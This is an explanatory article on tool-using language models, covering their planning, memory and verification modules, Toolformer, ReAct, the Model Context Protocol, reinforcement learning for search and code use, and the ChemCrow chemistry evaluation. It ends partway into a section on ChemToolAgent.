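# Tool-using language models and their planning, memory and verification modules: how they work and what the evidence shows

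## What is a tool-using language model, and what do its modules do?

A language model is a program that continues text. A tool-using language model is one that engineers have connected to other software, such as a search engine, a calculator or a code interpreter. Certain pieces of the model's text make that software run, and the results come back as more text. Engineers often add modules that draw up a plan, compare possible next steps, keep notes or check an answer before the system returns it. Claude Code and Codex, which write and repair software, are well-known systems of this kind.

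### The model by itself

A language model reads and writes tokens, units of text that are often shorter than a word. It uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, written p(zₙ₊₁ | z₁, …, zₙ) in *Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu et al., 2023). Ordinary software draws one token from those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Writing a paragraph takes a hundred or more rounds. The probabilities also depend on billions of numbers inside the model, which the developers adjust during training on a very large body of text and then leave fixed.

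A model's context window is the text it can read at one time. It has to hold the instructions, the question, every earlier step, every tool result and the answer in progress. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to a "working memory", separate from what the model learned in training. The company's current models have windows of a million tokens, according to its *Models overview*, or about 2,500 pages at Anthropic's estimate of 500 pages per 200,000 tokens. Accuracy and recall decline as the text in the window grows. A bare model has no memory between calls, according to Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), so if a fact from an earlier call matters, some other program must put it back into the window.

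A language model that generates text this way can't check the date. Claude Fable 5.1 came out on September 1, 2026 with training data that ends in June, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page. If a user asks it for today's date in December, it will guess unless the date is in its context window. *MRKL Systems* (Karpas, Abend and colleagues, 2022) points out that models can't access exchange rates or a company's client list for the same reason. A model can also write a program and then write text that looks exactly like the program's output, even though no computer has run it.

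Arithmetic used to be a well-known weakness of language models. Karpas and colleagues reproduce figures for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, that show its accuracy on addition falling from 100% for two-digit numbers to 80.4% for three digits, 25.5% for four and 9.3% for five. Three years later, GPT-4 still could not reliably multiply 12345 by 98765. In *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools*, Bran, Cox and colleagues (2023) attributed this failure to the model's design, which predicts the next words. The models of 2026 are far better at mathematics, but a calculator is still useful because it computes digits instead of predicting likely ones, and it takes little compute to run.

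### One small task, step by step

Suppose a language model has two tools, a web search and a calculator, and a user asks how many times as many people live in Norway as in Iceland. The surrounding software sends the model instructions, a description of each tool and the question.

The model's first output is a tool call, a short piece of structured text with the name of the search tool and the argument "population of Norway". A real example in Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* has the name `get_weather` and the argument `{"location": "San Francisco, CA"}`. Anthropic's *How tool use works* says the model "never runs anything on its own"; the developer's program, or for some tools Anthropic's servers, must read the request and carry it out. Here, the program runs the search and adds the result, say 5,600,000, to the text.

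The program then sends everything again, with the first call and its result added at the end. The model writes a second search call, for Iceland, and receives 390,000. In the third round it writes a calculator call, 5600000 / 390000, and receives 14.36. In the fourth it tells the user "about 14 times as many" and makes no tool call, which ends the run. In Anthropic's interface, every response includes a stop reason, and the developer's loop continues as long as that reason is a tool call.

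An agent is a language model running in a loop where it acts, reads the result and then chooses its next action. The scaffold is everything around the model that makes it an agent, from the instructions to the loop. Hugging Face uses "scaffold" for the instructions, tool descriptions and format, and "harness" for the code that runs the loop. Anthropic treats the two words as synonyms, which is simpler and loses little. A plain agent is one with only tools and a loop.

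Even this short run can go wrong in ways the calculator will not catch. The two population figures may come from different years, or the first may mistakenly be for Oslo. The calculator gives the right answer only if it receives the right numbers. Karpas and colleagues trained a model to pass sums to a calculator. After training on only one-digit numbers, it made no errors on additions of up to nine digits. But when they trained it on sums written in digits and tested it on sums written in words ("twenty seven plus thirteen"), accuracy fell to 15.6%. All of those errors arose when the model passed the sums to the calculator, which did the arithmetic itself.

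The cost of a run also grows faster than the number of calls, because the model rereads the whole text at each call. If the instructions, tool descriptions and question come to 1,000 tokens and each round adds 200, the model reads 1,000, 1,200, 1,400 and 1,600 tokens over the four calls, or 5,200 in all. In general, over n calls that start from b tokens and add d per round, it reads nb + dn(n−1)/2 tokens, and the second term grows with the square of n. Over forty calls it would read 196,000 tokens, nearly 38 times as many as over four. At the list price of Claude Fable 5.2, $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, the Norway question costs about five cents if the model writes 50 tokens per call.

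Long software tasks are at the far end of this curve. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *DigDig* (2026) reports research in which coding agents used about 1,000 times as many tokens as a chat about code, with most of the cost coming from rereading. Discounts for repeated text reduce the bill considerably. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic charges $0.25 per million tokens for cached text, compared with a list price of $10 for new text.

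### Where the modules enter

A module is a separable part of the scaffold that has one job and changes how the loop runs. A tool does something when the model calls it, such as fetching a page or dividing two numbers. If the scaffold requires every division to be done twice before it gives an answer, that rule is a module and the calculator is a tool. Sypherd and Belle (2024), in *Practical Considerations for Agentic LLM Systems*, found that most industry descriptions instead count tools as one of three modules around the model, along with planning and memory. Treating tools separately lets us ask what planning adds to an agent that already has tools.

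| Module | Input | Output | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | The task and the list of tools | A written list of steps | At least one model call, and the plan's tokens again in every later call |
| Tree search | The state of the work at one step | The best-scoring of several next steps | Several proposals and several scores at each step |
| Repeated sampling | The whole task | One answer out of several attempts | A full run per attempt, and a way to choose |
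| Memory | Facts and results from earlier work | The notes that bear on the current step | Writing notes, finding them and reading them |
| Verification | A step or a draft answer | A pass, a fail or a score, sometimes with comments | The check itself, and any work the agent must redo |

In the Norway task, a planning module would make an extra model call before any search to produce a plan such as "find both populations for the same year, then divide". The plain agent has no written plan and works out one step at a time, which Sypherd and Belle call implicit planning. The written plan's one useful addition here is the phrase "for the same year", which the agent uses extra tokens to reread three or four times.

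With tree search, the scaffold would collect several ideas from the model at each step, such as searching for Norway's population, searching for a ready-made ratio, or opening a United Nations table. After these candidates are scored, the agent continues from the best one, and the scaffold keeps the others in case that one fails. With three candidates at each of four steps, and one model call to generate each candidate and another to score it, the run takes 24 model calls, compared with four for the plain agent. Repeated sampling is a cruder method in which the agent does the whole task several times, say five, and the scaffold returns the most common answer.

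"Search" can mean two things here. One is retrieval, in which the agent fetches text from the web or a document store, for example to look up Norway's population. The other is tree search, in which the agent explores its own possible next steps. An agent can use either without the other.

A memory module would save the first result, "Norway, 5.6 million", with its source and year, in a file outside the context window. This task doesn't need the file, because the figure is still in the window at the division step. Hugging Face distinguishes short-term memory, which is what stays in the window during one run, from long-term memory, which the scaffold stores elsewhere and puts back in the window when it seems relevant. The file might be useful if the run lasted for hours and the early steps had to be cleared from the window. It might also help if the user came back next week with a question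 about Norway and Sweden, although the note might be out of date by then.

Verification is the last step before the answer goes out. The verifier could be a few lines of code that multiply 14.36 by 390,000 and compare the product with 5,600,000, or a second language model that receives the draft and the search results and looks for a mismatch in the years. It could also be the same model, given no new information and told to check its answer again, which is called self-critique. The code takes very little compute but can find only one kind of mistake. The model-based checks take more compute and cover more kinds of mistakes, but they can accept wrong answers. The share of wrong answers that a verifier accepts is its false acceptance rate.

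### From a text browser to days-long tasks

OpenAI's *WebGPT*, published in December 2021, already had most of these parts. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues trained GPT-3 to answer questions with a text-only web browser. The model could issue a few commands to search Bing, follow a link, find a phrase, scroll, quote a passage or stop. It began each step with a fresh context containing a written summary of the situation, which was its only memory of earlier steps. It saved quoted passages as references and composed its answer from them. To teach the model the browser commands, the team recorded about 6,000 demonstrations by people using the same browser. They then collected about 21,500 human comparisons between pairs of answers and used most of them to train a reward model, a verifier that predicts which answer people will prefer.

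The best version wrote 64 answers to each question and returned the one with the highest predicted score. Human judges preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time, and to the top-voted answers on Reddit, the source of the questions, 69% of the time.

MRKL (Karpas and colleagues at AI21 Labs, May 2022) puts a router in front of a set of "experts", among them a calculator, a currency converter, a database and other language models. The router, itself a small neural network, sends each request to whichever expert suits it, or to the general language model if none does. Adding an expert requires retraining only the router. Since then, the language model has largely taken over routing by writing its own tool calls. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) prompted a model to alternate written reasoning with actions. Toolformer learned during training where to insert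 tool calls. ChemCrow (Bran and colleagues) gave GPT-4 a set of 18 chemistry tools.

By 2025 such agents were commercial products. Anthropic's Research feature, from that year, has a lead agent that plans an inquiry and assigns parts of it to several other agents working in parallel. In 2026 the company advertises its Claude Fable 5 model for "days-long" tasks on its *Claude Fable 5.2* page. By comparison, WebGPT's browser sessions were limited to 100 actions.

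### Better, or better funded?

When a reward model chose among 64 attempts by WebGPT, the chosen answers beat single answers from the same model 68% of the time. Nakano and colleagues offered several explanations, the first of which was that many attempts may help simply because they use more computation. This difficulty has persisted in the field ever since. They also compared larger models that make fewer attempts with smaller models that make more, using a fixed amount of computation per answer. Some repeated sampling was worth the extra computation, but it was easy to do too much. The efficient number was about four attempts for their smallest model and 64 for the largest.

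Few demonstrations of new modules include a comparison like that. In March 2026 Anthropic described a scaffold with a planner, a generator that writes the code and an evaluator that clicks through the result looking for faults. Given a one-sentence request for a video game maker, the model alone produced a program in which the game did not respond to the controls, while the full scaffold produced a playable one. yx-yan's *How Anthropic Builds AI Agents That Don't Fall Apart* reports that the model alone took 20 minutes and cost $9, while the scaffold took six hours and cost $200. The improvement is real, but the evidence is one request, judged by the engineer who built the system. The same $200 would also pay for 22 runs of the model alone. All of them might have failed, or a few might have worked and been found with a simple test of the controls.

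Anthropic's Research feature poses the same problem with larger numbers. Its team of agents beat a single agent by 90.2% on the company's internal test, according to The AI Engineer's *How Anthropic Built Multi-Agent Deep Research*. But such teams use about 15 times as many tokens as a chat, while single agents use about four times as many, according to Anthropic figures quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Deploys Multiple Claude Agents for 'Research' Tool*. The AI Engineer adds that token use alone accounted for 80% of the variance in performance. This makes it hard to credit the 90.2% gain to dividing the work among agents without a further test, although the 80% figure is a correlation and a team might spend tokens in ways a single agent could not.

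A higher score after adding a planner, memory or verifier is limited evidence that the module is worth using, because the module takes tokens, money and time that could have gone to something simpler, such as more steps for the plain agent, a second attempt or a stronger model. The more useful comparison is between an agent with the module and a simpler system given the same resources.

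## How do language models come to call tools?

A language model trained only to continue ordinary text is poor at calling tools, because web pages and books contain almost no tool calls to imitate. For Toolformer, researchers had a model insert calls into web text and kept the ones that made the text easier to predict as training data. ReAct left the model unchanged and put a few worked examples in its prompt. Developers now describe each tool to the model in a standard format, and train models by letting them use tools and rewarding correct answers.

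### Toolformer: keeping the calls that help

Schick and colleagues started with GPT-J, an open model with 6.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and a large collection of web pages. They used five tools: a question-answering system, a Wikipedia search engine, a calculator, a translator and a calendar. For each tool, they wrote a prompt with a few examples of calls inside ordinary sentences. GPT-J then used these prompts to suggest calls to insert into the web pages.

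GPT-J assigns a probability at every position in a page to a marker that opens a tool call. The software keeps the positions where this probability exceeds a threshold, up to a maximum, and has the model write several candidate calls at each one. The software then runs all the calls and stores the results.

Many of these calls are useless, so the next step is a filter. It relies on the idea that a useful result makes the text after it easier to predict. For a call at position i, the measure is a weighted loss:

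Lᵢ(z) = − Σⱼ₌ᵢⁿ wⱼ₋ᵢ · log p(xⱼ | z, x₁, …, xⱼ₋₁)

Here x₁ to xₙ are the tokens of the page, p is the model's probability for a token, and z is extra text the software puts in front of the page. The loss is low when the model assigns high probabilities to the tokens that follow. The weights w for the first five tokens after the position are 1/3, 4/15, 1/5, 2/15 and 1/15, and the rest are zero.

The software computes this loss with three versions of z: nothing, the call without its result, and the call with its result. Lᵢ⁺ is the loss with the result, and Lᵢ⁻ is the smaller of the other two. The call survives only if

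Lᵢ⁻ − Lᵢ⁺ ≥ τ

where τ is a threshold that the team set separately for each tool. The version with the call but no result is there because the wording of a question can itself hint at what comes next, and the tool should get no credit for that.

One of the web pages contained the words "The Nile has an approximate length of 6,853 kilometers". Just before the number, GPT-J generated a possible call asking the question-answering system for the approximate length of the Nile, and the system returned 6,853 km. The loss fell by 2.08. If the loss uses natural logarithms, the answer made the next five tokens about eight times as probable on weighted geometric average, since e^2.08 ≈ 8. The team reports how many calls are kept at thresholds of 0.5, 1 and 2, and this one passes all three.

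Another page described a medical study in which 85 patients, or 23%, reached hospital alive. GPT-J generated a calculator call dividing 85 by 23. The result, 3.70, did not help it predict the words that followed, and the call scored −0.02. The filter sometimes makes mistakes. An advertisement about a "fast train to success" led to a Wikipedia search that returned an article on a 1971 pop single, and this call scored 0.92, enough to pass at the lowest threshold.

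The team put the surviving calls and their results into the pages, then fine-tuned GPT-J (continued its training) on this smaller set. When the finished model writes the arrow that comes before a result, the software pauses it, runs the tool, inserts the result and lets the model continue.

| Test | GPT-J | Toolformer, calls disabled | Toolformer, calls enabled | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASDiv (arithmetic word problems) | 7.5 | 14.8 | 40.4 | 14.0 |
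| Web Questions | 18.5 | 18.9 | 26.3 | 29.0 |
| Natural Questions | 12.8 | 12.6 | 17.7 | 22.6 |
| TriviaQA | 43.9 | 46.7 | 48.8 | 65.9 |

The column with calls disabled separates the effect of the tool from the effect of the extra training. On ASDiv, the training alone doubled GPT-J's score, perhaps because the training data included many correct calculations. The calculator added another 25.6 points, which raised the score far above that of GPT-3, a model with about 25 times as many parameters.

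Toolformer still trailed GPT-3 on the three question-answering sets. The team had switched off its question-answering tool for these tests because that tool had been trained on Natural Questions, which left Toolformer mainly with Wikipedia search. The search often returned poor matches, and Toolformer could not rephrase its query or look further down the results.

Schick and colleagues also applied the method to four smaller models, with 124 million to 1.6 billion parameters. Models below about 775 million parameters did about equally well with and without tools, although the Wikipedia search helped somewhat. Above that size, scores without tools rose, but scores with tools remained much higher.

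Toolformer was limited to one call per input so that it would not call tools forever. This ruled out obvious strategies such as completing "Cristiano Ronaldo plays for" by checking the date and then looking up his club in that year. Removing the limit would not have been enough, because the method generates calls for each tool independently and its training data therefore contain no examples in which one tool's output is used as another's input.

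The method also gives a slow, expensive call the same weight as a fast, cheap one if both lower the loss by the same amount. The team even encouraged calls by letting the model start one whenever the opening marker was among its ten most likely next tokens. Toolformer called a tool on all of Web Questions under this rule, but on only 8.5% under the usual rule, which requires the marker to be the single most likely token. Researchers are still working to reduce unnecessary calls, and *SAAS* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to do this for searches.

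### ReAct: thought, action, observation

Chains of calls became routine with ReAct. In their main experiments, Yao and colleagues did no training. They gave PaLM-540B, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, a few handwritten examples of solved tasks, and the model continued in the same pattern of thought, action and observation. A thought is text the model writes for its own later use, and it changes nothing outside the context window. An action is a command the software carries out, and the observation is the text that comes back. The paper treats a thought as an action with no observation by expanding the set of possible actions A to A ∪ L, where L is the space of all language.

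For questions about facts, the model had three commands. One returned the first five sentences of a Wikipedia article, one found the next sentence on the page that contained a given phrase, and one submitted the answer. On the Norway task from the previous section, the model might write that it needs both populations, then search for Norway. If the first five sentences don't give the population, the model can note this in its next thought and then search the page for the word "population". Toolformer could not react to an unhelpful result like this.

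The team tested ReAct on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two or more Wikipedia articles, and on FEVER, where the model must judge whether Wikipedia supports a claim.

| Method with PaLM-540B | HotpotQA (exact match, %) | FEVER (accuracy, %) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 28.7 | 57.1 |
| Reasoning alone | 29.4 | 56.3 |
| Reasoning alone, majority of 21 samples | 33.4 | 60.4 |
| Acting alone | 25.7 | 58.9 |
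| ReAct | 27.4 | 60.9 |
| Best combination of ReAct and majority vote | 35.1 | 64.6 |

On HotpotQA, ReAct did slightly worse than both reasoning alone and answering directly with no reasoning or tools. The best combination ran ReAct first and used a majority vote over reasoning-only answers if ReAct had no answer after seven steps. It scored 35.1, only 1.7 points above the majority vote alone.

The result on ALFWorld was very different. ALFWorld is a text game set in a simulated house, where the player has to find and use objects, for example to examine a paper under a desk lamp. A house can have more than 50 locations, and a task can take an expert more than 50 steps. With the best of six prompts for each method, ReAct completed 71% of the games and acting alone completed 45%. ReAct averaged 57% over its six prompts, and even its worst prompt, at 48%, did better than the best one for acting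 alone. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, ReAct's success rate was 40.0%, against 30.1% for acting alone.

This contrast comes partly from the choice of baseline. The ALFWorld result compares ReAct with acting alone, and the same comparison on HotpotQA also favors ReAct, but by only 1.7 points. A model that only reasons can't play ALFWorld at all, because it has to act to find out which drawer holds the pepper shaker. But a model can often answer a HotpotQA question from what it learned in training (direct answers scored 28.7%), so the tool had less to add.

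The thoughts were also more useful in the long games. Without them, PaLM failed to break goals into smaller ones or lost track of the state of the house. In one game, it kept producing actions that were impossible because the pepper shaker was not in the sink. A short note such as "now I need to clean it" stays in the context window and helps with the next twenty steps. HotpotQA runs that ended in a correct answer rarely took as many as seven steps, so there was less to keep track of.

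Searching also brought new ways to fail. Yao and colleagues read 50 correct and 50 incorrect HotpotQA runs for each method. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of failures when the model only reasoned and none of ReAct's. Reasoning errors accounted for 47% of ReAct's failures, compared with 16% when the model only reasoned. ReAct's reasoning errors included runs in which the model kept repeating the same thoughts and actions. In another 23% of ReAct's failures, the search returned nothing useful and the model had trouble recovering.

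*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes the explanation for the ALFWorld result. It attributes the performance to the close similarity between the examples in the prompt and the test tasks, rather than to interleaving thoughts with actions. Trivial changes to the examples, such as replacing words with synonyms, also affected the results. These findings are a serious problem for ReAct as a theory of why models plan better, but they matter less to engineers, who use some form of the loop in nearly every current agent.

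Results in the original ReAct paper already suggested that prompting was a stopgap. When Yao and colleagues prompted smaller PaLM models, with 8 and 62 billion parameters, ReAct was the worst of four methods on HotpotQA. After they fine-tuned those models on 3,000 successful ReAct runs, it became the best of the four. The fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model beat every prompting method with the 62-billion-parameter model, and the fine-tuned 62-billion-parameter model beat every prompting method with PaLM-540B.

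### Tool descriptions and the Model Context Protocol

ReAct's commands followed a format that only its prompt and a small program used. Model companies have replaced such formats with function calling, also known as tool use. The model receives tool descriptions and returns structured calls, as in the Norway task, in a format it learned in training. Anthropic says its Claude models decide when to call a tool based on the user's request and the tool's description, so a vague description can lead to a wrong choice.

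A tool definition has a name, a description and a schema for the arguments. An example in LiteLLM's *Anthropic tool search* defines a tool named `get_weather` that gets the current weather for a location. Its schema has one required argument, `location`, of type string, with the note "The city and state, e.g. San Francisco, CA". With this schema, the software can reject a call that leaves out the location or gives a number instead, but not one that gives "San Francisco, CA" when the user meant San Francisco in Argentina.

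Without a common standard, developers would have to connect every application to every service separately. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that began at Anthropic in November 2024, lets the owner of a service write one server that any compatible application can use. The application gets a list of tools from the server, passes their definitions to the model, and forwards the model's calls to the server. In an example from the maintainers, a request uses the method `tools/call` to call the tool `search` with the argument "otters". Model Context Protocol's *One Year of MCP* (2025) described MCP as the de facto standard. By July 2026, its main software kits had close to half a billion downloads a month, according to Model Context Protocol (2026), although such counts include automated installations.

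The July 2026 version made the protocol stateless. Previously, an application opened a session with a server, which kept track of it between calls. Now every request carries all the information the server needs, so any copy of the server can answer it. If a tool has to keep something between calls, such as a shopping basket, it returns an identifier, which the model passes back as an argument in the next call. The maintainers found that this works better than hidden session data because the model can read the identifier and use it with other tools. A tool can also request more input, such as confirmation before deleting data, and the application then repeats the call with the answer attached.

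Because tools are now easy to connect, people often give a model far more of them than it needs. A typical setup with five services uses about 55,000 tokens for definitions before any work begins, according to Anthropic's *Tool search tool*. At the list price of Claude Fable 5.2, reading them costs 44 cents per model call, while the whole Norway task cost about five cents. Caching can greatly reduce this cost, and the new version of MCP helps by returning tool lists in a fixed order, which keeps the cached text valid. But the definitions still take up room in the context window, and Claude gets much worse at picking the right tool when it has more than 30 to 50 to choose from.

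Anthropic's remedy is to load tool definitions on demand. The developer marks most tools as deferred, and the model starts with little more than a search tool for finding them. It then loads the three to five it needs, which typically cuts the tokens used for definitions by more than 85%. *Advanced Tool Use on the Claude Developer Platform*, a set of notes on Anthropic's features, reports that tool search raised the accuracy of Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, from 49% to 74%. However, the model has to guess from the task what kind of tool might exist.

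### Calls written as code

With ordinary function calling, every result passes through the model, even if the model only copies it into the next call. *Code execution with MCP* (Willison, 2025) identifies this as a second drawback of the protocol, after the tool descriptions. Instead, the model can write a short program that calls the tools. The program runs in a closed environment and returns to the model only what it prints.

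For the Norway task, the program would look up two populations, divide them and print 14.36. The model would run twice, once to write the program and once to answer the user, instead of four times. With the figures from the previous section, it would read 2,200 tokens instead of 5,200. This works only if the lookup tool returns a plain number. If it returns a web page, the model has to read the page to find the figure, so it may as well call the tools one at a time.

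Calling tools through code can save many tokens when the intermediate data are large. In an example from the notes on Anthropic's features, the model has to find which team went over its third-quarter budget. Ordinary calls put more than 2,000 expense items in the context window, while code puts only three names there. The notes report an average saving of 37% of tokens on complex tasks.

Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* reports a larger saving on a task that moves a document from Google Drive to Salesforce, a sales database. The tool definitions are files in a folder, and the agent opens only those it needs. Token use falls from 150,000 to 2,000 (98.7%). This is the company's own illustration, and most of the saving seems to come from leaving out unneeded definitions, which a tool search would also do. Willison, a programmer who writes widely about these tools, had by then stopped using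 MCP with coding agents. He found that ordinary command-line programs and code libraries did the same jobs more effectively.

### Rewarding right answers

A clear description doesn't guarantee that the model will use the tool well. Since 2025, researchers have increasingly used reinforcement learning to teach this skill. The model attempts a task with real tools, a program scores the outcome, and training makes the tokens of successful attempts more likely, so nobody has to write out the right sequence of calls. *PaperSearchQA* (2026) credits two projects from March 2025, Search-R1 and R1-Searcher, as the first open search agents trained with a reward for the final answer. It adds that closed systems such as OpenAI's o3 were probably trained this way earlier.

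In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters and a search engine over a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. The model reasons, writes a query between two markers, and receives three passages. It repeats this until it answers or reaches a limit on the number of actions. The reward is 1 if the answer exactly matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise, so the model gets no separate reward for searching, writing good queries or following the format.

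A single score for a long run has to become a signal for each token. One common method, called GRPO, has the model attempt the same question several times and compares the rewards:

Aₖ = (rₖ − mean of all r) / (standard deviation of all r)

If one of four attempts is right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the successful attempt gets an advantage A of about +1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58. Training then raises the probability of every token that the model wrote in the successful attempt and lowers the probability of those it wrote in the others. If all four succeed or all four fail, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Search-R1's main results use an older method, PPO, in which a second network estimates the expected reward, but PPO also reinforces attempts that do better than expected.

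The text of a run also contains passages that came from Wikipedia. If training treated them like the rest, a success would teach the model to reproduce whatever passages it had happened to retrieve, and a failure would teach it to avoid them. Jin and colleagues therefore give each token yₜ a switch I(yₜ), which is 1 if the model wrote it and 0 if it came from the search engine. Leaving aside some terms that keep each update small, training increases

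(1/M) · Σₜ I(yₜ) · Aₜ · log p(yₜ | question, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where M is the number of tokens that the model wrote. The model still reads the retrieved passages, and they affect the probability of every later token, but they are not themselves a target. This masking made a large difference. The 7-billion model averaged 43.1% over seven question-answering sets with it and 34.3% without. *R1-Searcher* (2025) uses the same technique, and *R-Search* (2025) explains that unmasked documents add noise to the training signal. *R-Search* has the model write down the evidence it found in its own words, and leaves that part unmasked, since the model did produce it.

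Search-R1's 43.1% is well ahead of the other methods' scores. Prompting the 7-billion-parameter model to search and reason in several rounds gave 23.9% with IRCoT and 20.6% with Search-o1. Retrieving passages once, before the model answers, gave 30.4%, and reinforcement learning without a search engine gave 27.6%. Search-R1's gains extend to the five datasets it was not trained on.

Training was clearly better than prompting in each case, but the gain ranged from 8 to 23 points depending on the setup. Search-o1, which relies on prompting, scored higher with the 3-billion-parameter model (25.5%) than with the 7-billion one, which suggests that small models follow such prompts erratically. The best 3-billion version of Search-R1, trained with GRPO, reached 33.6%, eight points above Search-o1. In a later comparison in *R²-Searcher* (2026), with at most three rounds of search, Search-o1 averaged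 19.1% and Search-R1 31.0%.

Feng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *ReTool*, did the same for a code interpreter and competition mathematics. They took written solutions, replaced the hand calculations with code and its output, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on these examples. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning, using a reward of +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. They masked the interpreter's output during this training. They gave no reward for code that merely ran, to discourage the model from writing useless programs to earn reward. The model received the interpreter's error messages and learned to correct its own code.

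On AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for high school students, the model scored 26.7% before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on the examples raised its score to 40.9%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 67.0%. A model trained in the same two stages without an interpreter reached 40.0%, after more than twice as many training steps. During reinforcement learning, responses also shortened by about 40%, from roughly 10,000 tokens to 6,000, because a few lines of code replaced long calculations. Few additions to a language model both improve accuracy and reduce the number of tokens.

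### What the work of 2026 adds

ReTool started from a model that was weak at mathematics, whereas Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, started from models that already reasoned at length. They found that giving these models a Python interpreter made them worse. The accuracy of Qwen3-30B-Thinking on BeyondAIME, a harder set of problems, fell from 66% to 58%, even though the model almost never called the interpreter.

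Their remedy also has two stages. They first fine-tuned the model on solutions by a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, which tends to run many short pieces of code. They then used reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer. To encourage tool use, they chose problems that are very hard to solve without a tool. The 30-billion-parameter model then scored 71.0% on BeyondAIME without the interpreter and 82.5% with it. As with Toolformer, part of the gain came from the training (about 5 points) and part from the tool (11.5 points).

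The results depended on the training data and the length of the first stage, fine-tuning. When a 4-billion-parameter model learned only from solutions with code, its score on problems fell from 54.3% to 34.1% when it had no tool. It still wrote programs, made up their output, and often ran out of tokens. Adding plain-text solutions to the training data raised the score to 49.0%. For the 30-billion-parameter model, reinforcement learning worked after eight rounds of fine-tuning but collapsed after one or sixteen. After one round, the model habitually called the tool but had not learned to use it well. After sixteen, it had begun to copy quirks of its teacher.

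Many researchers have tried to improve on the simple reward by also scoring individual steps. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (Zhao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) compared Search-R1's reward with three such methods, using the same data and code. The simple reward had the best average in three of five settings. The document collection affected results more than the choice of method did. Of the 9,000 training questions, 3,321 depended on documents missing from the usual copy of Wikipedia. Search-R1's model still answered 1,697 of these correctly at least once, so training was partly rewarding it for guessing from memory. Adding the missing documents improved results by 2 to 6 points. The format of the tool call had an effect of similar size. With the simple reward, Qwen3-8B averaged 49.5% in the format it had already learned and 42.4% in Search-R1's.

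This is good evidence that a more elaborate reward isn't necessarily better, at least for question answering with small models. Scores for partial progress may be more useful in longer tasks, where a model can fail every attempt. *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026) describes a 35-billion-parameter agent that gets a reward for full success and a second score that ranks its failed runs by how close they came.

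All these gains were measured in tests that limit the number of turns. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, varied that limit and compared models before and after training. The trained models were clearly ahead when they had many turns, but with few turns their lead shrank, and on some tasks the untrained model did better.

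Zhu and colleagues put Qwen3-4B in identical situations before and after training and scored its next step. On a coding task, the trained version took the better step in only 46.8% of situations. When they first inserted a mistake, that rose to 67.3%, and the trained version went on to solve 38.5% of these tasks, against 22.9% for the untrained one. Training had made the model better at recovering from errors, which takes extra turns, but had not improved its ordinary steps. They then varied the limit on turns during training, a method they call BudgetMix RL, and this improved results under both low and high limits.

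## When do tools raise accuracy, and when do they lower it?

Tools raise accuracy most when the model can't do a task alone and the tool can. On questions the model already answers well, tools often add nothing and sometimes turn right answers into wrong ones. Both effects appear in chemistry, where some problems need specialized programs and databases and others need mainly general knowledge and reasoning.

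### ChemCrow and its graders

ChemCrow runs GPT-4 in a ReAct loop with 18 tools. They search the web and the scientific literature, look up prices, check for explosives and controlled chemicals, predict reaction products and plan syntheses. One converts a molecule's name into a SMILES string, a line of text that encodes its structure. Another sends a plan to a robotic laboratory at IBM, where ChemCrow made an insect repellent and three known catalysts. All four syntheses worked, but Bran and colleagues acknowledge that a person using the same tools one by one would probably have got the same result.

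The team compared ChemCrow with GPT-4 without tools on 14 tasks, such as planning the synthesis of a drug or explaining a reaction. Four expert chemists judged both answers to each task. To hide which system wrote each answer, the team shuffled the order and had ChemCrow's answers summarized in a plainer style. A separate copy of GPT-4, told to act as a chemistry teacher, also graded the answers.

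Chemists strongly preferred ChemCrow, which uses tools, to GPT-4 without tools. In the first version of *ChemCrow* (Bran, Cox and colleagues, 2023), which covers 13 tools and 12 tasks, they scored ChemCrow 9.25 out of 10 for correctness and scored GPT-4 4.79. For task completion, the scores were 9.62 and 6.87. A GPT-4 grader rated the two systems about equal in that version, and in the final version it gave higher scores to the answers written without tools.

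One task was to plan a synthesis of Takemoto's catalyst. ChemCrow proposed a single reaction, with a solvent, temperature and time, and the chemists rated it highly. GPT-4 proposed a long route that had needless steps and did not lead to the catalyst. The GPT-4 grader gave the long route the higher mark and wrote that it "demonstrates a deep understanding of organic synthesis".

This disagreement comes partly from the instructions, which asked the GPT-4 grader only whether an answer addressed the task and whether the thinking seemed right, while the chemists also judged the chemistry. But the human evaluators also put ChemCrow well ahead on completing the task, which the grader was asked to assess. A study that relied on the grader alone would have concluded that the 18 chemistry tools did not help. Bran and colleagues conclude that a model that lacks the knowledge to solve a problem also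 lacks the knowledge to grade it, and goes by how fluent and complete an answer looks. If so, a model is least reliable as a judge on the tasks where tools should help most.

The chemists' assessment also has limits. The team used only fourteen tasks, designed them to test the use of chemistry tools, and instructed ChemCrow to favor tools over its own knowledge. GPT-4 did better on easy tasks that it could answer from memory, such as the synthesis of paracetamol. When the team ran one task five times, ChemCrow found the right products with its tools every time, but in two runs the model misread a SMILES string and drew a wrong conclusion from it.

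### The same models with and without tools

A stronger test needs more questions, with known answers. In *ChemToolAgent*, Yu, Baker and colleagues (2024) built an improved version of ChemCrow with 29 tools, 16 of them new. They tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with and without these tools on 50 questions from each of 14 specialized tasks, and on 386 exam questions.

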